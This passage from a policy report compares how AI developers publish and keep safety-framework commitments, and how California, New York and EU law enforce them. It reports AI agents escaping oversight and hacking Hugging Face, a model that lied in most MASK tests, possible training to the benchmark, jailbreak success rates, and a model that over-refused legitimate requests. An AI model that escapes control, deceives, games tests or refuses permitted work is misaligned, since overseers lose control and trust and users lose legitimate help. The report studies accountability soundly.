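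The post includes no reply from Anthropic, but it discusses the defence that only the April release counted. A better defence is that neither release counted, because the general public could not use the model. In that case, Anthropic would have published its analysis voluntarily, and the reference in the system card would be a drafting mistake. This defence fits the ordinary meaning of "public", but the post's reading is more consistent with Anthropic's own explanation, so the accusation is reasonable but unproven.

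A second deadline was even more flexible. The policy required a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared, but the policy did not say how soon Anthropic had to make the determination. According to the post, Anthropic met the deadline if it made the determination on 9 March or later, or if it never judged the additional risk significant.

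Anthropic had described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not establish whether the increase was significant. The post's author considered it unclear whether Anthropic had breached the rule, although Claude Opus 4.6, which the author consulted, described the case for a breach as strong. The author also doubted that these details mattered much for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic could follow a checklist.

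An evaluator with employee-like access could resolve part of this by asking Anthropic whether and when it made the determination. Asking would take far less work than estimating the pace of AI research, and the answer would probably reveal little of use to competitors.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

Some disputes concern missing documents. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

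The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher gives the group's account of the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

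The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Some of the higher score could also have come from the reasoning mode itself.

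The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, is about carrying out evaluations, and Google said it had carried them out. If that is true, Google may have kept this promise even if Gallagher is right about the model. For a week, the public would still have had no way to check this, which is a failure of transparency whether or not it breached the framework.

### Precise promises and candid companies

Outsiders can prove that a company broke a promise only if the promise is specific enough to check. Gallagher's clearest example is xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as a coding agent. If Gallagher describes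 the rule accurately, xAI clearly broke its promise.

Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider pausing" could never be breached so clearly. Whatever the two companies did, a count of proven breaches would favour Anthropic here because its promise was vaguer. Such a count would also favour a company that deleted a rule just before breaking it.

xAI's precise limit did at least let outsiders see the problem. They could also see that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That score might reflect a real improvement or training aimed at the benchmark, and the number alone cannot show which. But if critics punish only breaches they can prove, companies will learn to write promises that nobody can test.

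Openness also distorts the count of breaches, because outsiders often find them in what companies disclose. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring fell short and that it lacked a robust test for autonomy. Without those disclosures, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence that OpenAI had not followed its framework. The case against Anthropic over Mythos Preview likewise rests on dates and descriptions that Anthropic published.

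Companies also disclose failures that nobody had alleged. Anthropic itself revealed that its biological filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at that model's capability level, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Someone tallying failures could count several against Anthropic from that update alone, and none against a competitor that had made the same errors but published nothing.

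### What a fair count would divide by

A count of breaches needs a total to compare it with. The number of promises in a framework is a poor choice, because the conditions that trigger many if-then promises have never occurred. Anthropic has promised to delay models in two situations, and it maintains that neither has arisen. Counting those promises as kept would give the company credit for promises it has not had to act on.

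Dividing the breaches found by the number of promises that came due is better, but it doesn't account for how many of those promises outsiders could check. In this invented example, company A writes precise promises and publishes a lot, while company B does neither. Outsiders find every breach among the promises they can check.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that came due | 100 | 100 |
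| Promises broken | 10 | 40 |
| Promises outsiders could check | 60 | 5 |
| Breaches outsiders found | 6 | 2 |
| Breaches found per promise due | 6% | 2% |
| Breaches found per promise checked | 10% | 40% |

Company A has three times as many known breaches as the other company, although it breaks its promises a quarter as often. The fairest denominator is the number of promises that came due and that outsiders could check, because only the last row, which uses it, ranks the two companies correctly.

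Even this rate can be unreliable when few promises are checked. If the checked promises were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 21% for company A and from about 5% to 85% for company B. The intervals overlap, so an outsider with only these results could not be confident that B was worse, because B's secrecy left too few promises to check.

The promises that outsiders can check are unlikely to be a random sample of all the promises in a framework. A company has more reason to keep a promise when others can see whether it has done so, so the rate at which it breaks checkable promises may understate how often it breaks the rest. Evaluators with inside access could test this by choosing promises at random from the whole framework, including those that leave no public trace. They would need the right to publish the result for each promise, even if they had to withhold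 the evidence.

Somebody also has to record the promises companies kept. The critics of GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and Deep Think each started from a suspected breach, which cannot show how many similar promises the same company kept. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is a better model because they checked every company against every indicator. A similar study of safety frameworks would need to mark promises as kept, broken, not yet due or impossible to check, so that silence did not automatically count as failure.

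Breaches also differ in importance. Publishing a risk discussion several weeks late and releasing a model that exceeds a stated danger limit would each add one to the count. A fair comparison would report serious breaches separately and record whether the company or an outsider discovered each one.

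## Which developers leave a public record and what the law requires

Outsiders can compare what developers do only where the developers, or someone checking on them, have published a record of it. Nearly all the determinations, safeguard results and delays discussed so far come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's index covers six more companies. The table compares all nine on four kinds of record, using the institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026 and some other documents.

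| Developer | Capability determination | Safeguard report | Attributed delay | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several, up to Critical for Astra | Yes | Parts of Astra's development and release | METR and watchdog groups |
| Anthropic | Several, up to CB-1 | Yes, with a later correction | Unclear | METR, with inside access |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold only | Partial | None found | A watchdog's questions about Deep Think |
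| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards | Yes, with details withheld | None found | Red-teaming by third parties |
| xAI | Test scores set against a limit | Brief | None found | Critics compared its scores with its limit |
| Mistral | No published thresholds | Unclear | No published trigger | Safety benchmarks |
| Z.ai | No published thresholds | Some measures described | No published trigger | Safety benchmarks |
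| Alibaba Cloud | No published thresholds | Some measures described | No published trigger | Safety benchmarks |
| DeepSeek | No published thresholds | Some measures described | No published trigger | Safety benchmarks and US government tests |

A company marked "None found" may or may not have delayed anything. If a company has published no thresholds, two of the four records cannot exist, because a determination requires a threshold and an attributed delay requires a written trigger.

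### Meta's reports on Muse Spark

Outside the leading three, Meta has the fullest record. On 8 April 2026 it replaced its original framework with a longer one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also released a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, that day. Meta announced both in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

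Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) applies this framework to an updated model. A model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of the framework's catastrophe scenarios. Meta tests the model without safeguards, then adds them and rates the remaining risk on the same scale. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. After adding them, it rated the risk "moderate or lower" in every area and released the model.

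Muse Spark 1.1 therefore has two ratings. Meta and Anthropic both required safeguards because they were worried about what their models could do without them. Comparing Meta's final rating with Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5 would obscure this similarity, because Meta's model would appear below the threshold while Anthropic's was treated as above it.

Meta's wording also varies within the document. In the opening summary, Meta says it cannot rule out high risk in either area. In the governance section, it says the model "reaches" the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and uses the weaker "cannot rule out" only for cyberattacks. In a later summary, it says the model "demonstrated" cyber capabilities at the high level. A researcher could defensibly code the cyber result as either "reached" or "cannot rule out".

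The cyber finding was new for this version. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 93% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, up from 65% for its predecessor. But on its two lowest-scoring cyber benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, it succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 15% and 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta may have been cautious, or its threshold may be easier to reach than OpenAI's.

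Meta ran many of its safeguard tests on competitors' models too, which allows a more direct comparison than the companies' separate figures. In one test, requests for help with cyber misuse succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39% against GPT-5.5 and 43% against Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 also wrongly refused 5.7% of legitimate requests, more than any of the others, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. Meta also chose the tests. Companies disagree about where legitimate security work ends and misuse begins, and a test that uses one company's definition will tend to favour that company's model.

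Meta withheld some details of its safeguards, arguing that publishing them would weaken the protection. Outsiders can see how often the model refuses, but they have less information about what else would stop an attacker who got past a refusal.

Outside involvement was also limited. Third parties tested how well the model resisted misuse and instructions hidden in its data, but Meta itself decided whether the model had reached a threshold. For the original Muse Spark, Meta used PropensityBench, a test that researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI developed. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* explains that Meta's own scientists ran it. Meta has also owned almost half of Scale AI since 2025, so its use of PropensityBench is only weak evidence of an independent check.

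Meta has published several reports on one family of models, including the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that coordinates several agents to work on harder problems. Researchers can compare these reports to see whether Meta's tests and safeguards are changing.

### Thinner records elsewhere

xAI has a framework and publishes some test results, but the Future of Life Institute found nothing on whether its models could automate AI research. It also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which it said made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". That is hard to square with Gallagher's account of an xAI rule against releasing models that lied more than half the time. xAI may have changed the rule since August 2025, or the institute may have discounted it because xAI released a model that exceeded the limit.

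Mistral has published no full framework, and the institute reported that Mistral's leaders publicly and "consistently downplay" risks from the most capable models. Regulators may know more because Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the most capable models give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office, though the public may never see the whole document.

The institute also found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. But a company without a framework can still have safeguards to report. The institute credited Z.ai with some protections against threats from models used inside the company, and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek described the filters on its own service in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature*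 paper on the model R1.

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models without its cooperation because it releases their weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Because the US government regards Chinese AI as a rival, the result is worth repeating, and anyone with the weights can do so. Such tests cover the model but not the filters or monitoring that DeepSeek runs around it.

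Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is unusual in having rated other developers' models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted recent models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, which would require suspending development or deployment. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. The exercise provides an outside check on the models' developers but did not commit them to act on the results.

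The Future of Life Institute does not grade Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese company Moonshot, so they lack even this common evidence. In July 2025, Amazon published a determination, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, which concluded from automated tests, expert red-teaming and studies with human participants that the model was safe to release under Amazon's framework. Microsoft has a framework too, but it also sells access to OpenAI's models, so a determination about a model its customers use may appear in OpenAI's documents. Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models, so outsiders have the same opportunity as with DeepSeek's.

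### What an empty cell can mean

A blank in the table may mean that the company has no framework, that it has one but no model near a threshold, that it did the work without publishing it, or that it did not do the work.

Outsiders can usually find out whether a company has published a framework. They can also estimate whether a model is near a threshold by testing it or comparing it with one whose developer has published a finding. For example, if a Chinese model matched GPT-5.3-Codex on a wide range of cyber tests, OpenAI would probably have rated it High. That would not show where the Chinese developer would have set its own threshold.

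A reader of public documents normally cannot tell whether a company has done a piece of work in private or has not done it at all. An employee, an evaluator with inside access or a regulator with the power to demand documents could tell.

The blanks under attributed delays show the limits of this reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 2.5 Pro below every critical level, so its framework gave no reason to delay that model. Meta could not say the same of Muse Spark 1.1, so its framework required it to reduce the risk before release. Meta may have had the safeguards ready in time, especially against biological and chemical weapons, where it could reuse much of what it had built for the original Muse Spark. Or it may have postponed the release without saying so. The public record does not show which happened, and if the safeguards worked, the absence of a delay does not indicate a breach.

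Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks. They may have internal rules that would stop a release, and may even have used them, but outsiders cannot attribute a delay to a framework without a published rule to compare it with.

### What the law makes public

Legislators have begun to require some of these records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

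| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Framework and transparency disclosures | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regulator only | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
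| If a company breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | No separate fine, but the company may be breaching the Act |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

SB 53's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, their transparency reports must cover each model's capabilities, risk assessment results, third-party evaluations and safeguards. In this report's terms, the law requires something close to a determination and a safeguard report, plus some information about outside checks.

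The law does not require companies to disclose that they delayed a model or why. A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, so a company that shelves a model for safety reasons does not have to publish anything about it. The EU also ties its model reports to a release. Companies will therefore continue to decide whether to tell the public about delays.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in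 immediate danger of death or serious injury.

From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents once a year, as McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, explains. Readers may be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but they won't see which companies had them, so the summaries will not help anyone compare developers.

The state can also learn whether work that looks missing was done but not published. SB 53 protects employees who report violations and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who knows that a company skipped a promised test can report it, which comparing published documents could not establish.

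SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable against the company that wrote it. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, counts a company's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

A company can still lawfully drop a promise from its framework before breaking it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should reduce the silent revisions that Zhu found, at least for changes that companies accept are material. But the threat of a penalty also gives companies a new reason to write vague promises.

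Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in Davis Polk's words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation.

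The EU relies more on private disclosure. Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate that risk. A signatory that ignores its framework is not following the Code, which weakens its claim to be complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign, though the Act still binds it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still published a long report on Muse Spark 1.1, so a developer that refuses to sign does not necessarily publish less.

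The maximum fine for a single violation is much larger in the EU than in California. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, though a company could face penalties for several violations at once.

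### Enforcement up to early December 2026

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which the hack did not. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

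California acted through laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena alongside wider monitoring of the industry. On 16 November he sued. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

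The complaint is nevertheless about the gap between text and practice. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

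The suit also seeks a court order to stop the risky activities, which could matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million penalty. That may be one reason the state used the older laws, although it has not said why.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. If the state is right, even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to tell whether a company did the work without publishing it or never did it.

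The case has already added to the public record through the complaint, which states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A trial could also bring out internal documents. But litigation will reveal such details only about the company being sued, so OpenAI may soon look worse than competitors that haven't had to disclose theirs.

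European enforcement is at an earlier stage. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. On 1 September it sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. The requests are not findings that any company broke the law, and the answers go to the Commission.

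New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January. In California, OpenAI was accused of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave the state an early opportunity to test developers' duty to follow their frameworks. OpenAI says it followed the law. No case described here has settled how strictly a court would read a framework that a company wrote for itself.

### When the law causes the similarity

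Disclosure laws help outsiders compare developers but make convergence harder to interpret. If all large developers publish a framework with the same headings and a report with each model, they may have settled on the same way of managing risk, or they may only be meeting the same legal requirements.

New York's and California's laws are becoming more alike. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's original bill required a "safety and security protocol", while the amended act requires a "frontier AI framework", which is California's term. Before the amendments passed, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that the two states would "have largely converged" on a regulatory framework. A developer that writes one document to satisfy both laws will use the shared terms regardless of what its engineers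 do.

Companies already seem to be responding to the law. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law cannot explain all of the resemblance between frameworks, because METR had found common elements in those published well before SB 53 took effect, but it is a plausible cause of much of the change since then.

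In a hypothetical group of ten developers, three publish safeguard reports and five have effective safeguards. Of the 45 possible pairs of developers, 24 (53%) match on publishing, meaning that both publish or neither does, and 20 (44%) match on having effective safeguards. A law then makes all ten publish. Every pair now matches on publishing, so a comparison of the reports alone would show complete convergence. But if the same five developers have effective safeguards as before, agreement on safeguards is still 44%.

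The law could instead have pushed the other five to build effective safeguards. Agreement would then reach 100% on both measures, and the convergence would be substantive even though the law caused it. Similar conduct under legal pressure is therefore still evidence of substantive convergence, but similar documents are weak evidence of it, because developers could publish them with or without effective safeguards.

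Researchers could look at what the law does not require. SB 53 requires a summary of safeguards but does not set a success rate against attackers, so if developers' measured success rates moved closer together, the reporting duty alone would not explain the change. Delays are also informative, because no law requires companies to announce them.

Comparing companies the law covers with companies it doesn't would be less reliable. Companies below SB 53's revenue limit are smaller and may have less capable models, while the large ones sell in California, New York and the EU and are subject to all three regimes. Following the same developers before and after each deadline would help, but the incidents of summer 2026 happened after SB 53 took effect and before the RAISE Act did, so any change could be a response to the incidents.

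*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government the power to verify what they say. On this view, similar documents are useful mainly because officials can check them against each other, which is possible only if the documents contain verifiable details.

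### What a comparable record would contain

For each decision about a model, outsiders would need the same basic facts from every developer. They need the exact model and threshold, because both change between versions. They need the dates when the finding was made and published, to establish whether safeguards were in place in time. They also need to know what share of use the safeguards cover, who attacked them, and what any outside evaluator was allowed to see and publish.

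The next table checks nine such fields for Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1 and for OpenAI's account of Astra. OpenAI spread its account over several posts in August and September, which the table treats as one.

| Field | Meta on Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold text | Yes | Yes |
| Finding, in consistent words | Partly; the wording varies | Yes; "cannot rule out", then "meets" |
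| Date of the finding | No; only the report is dated | Partly; the first finding is dated, the second is not |
| Test conditions | Yes | Partly; it is unclear how much experts steered the model |
| Safeguard coverage | Partly; some safeguards withheld | Yes, for monitoring |
| Results of attacks on safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Outside check | Partly | Partly |
| Planned and actual release dates | No planned date | Partly; a delay of "several weeks" |

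Meta supplies four of the nine fields in full and three in part, while OpenAI supplies five in full and four in part. This difference is too small to rank them, especially since OpenAI spread its information over several posts and had a delay to explain. The scores also don't measure the quality of the disclosures.

Meta is more precise about how it tested. It distinguishes between the model without system-level safeguards, the full system that customers use, and a variant that was never trained to refuse. The distinction matters because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Meta also left Claude out of several biology comparisons because Claude refused too many questions for its scores to mean much. A record that gave only a model's name and score would not show which version was tested or whether refusals affected the result.

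Meta's and OpenAI's public records are weakest on timing and outside checks. Meta's section on governance describes a release to a small group of external users before the launch, but gives no date for that release or for the decision that the model was safe enough. OpenAI also gives no date for its finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that either company made its decisions in the order its framework required.

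Even complete records would not make safeguard results comparable while each company uses its own tests. A common test would have to come from an outside evaluator or a regulator.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act and could ask for these fields in a standard form. California faces a similar choice. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the questions the state must settle early. Some safeguards have to stay secret, and companies will want to protect their research, but withholding the date of a decision is much harder to justify once the model is on sale.
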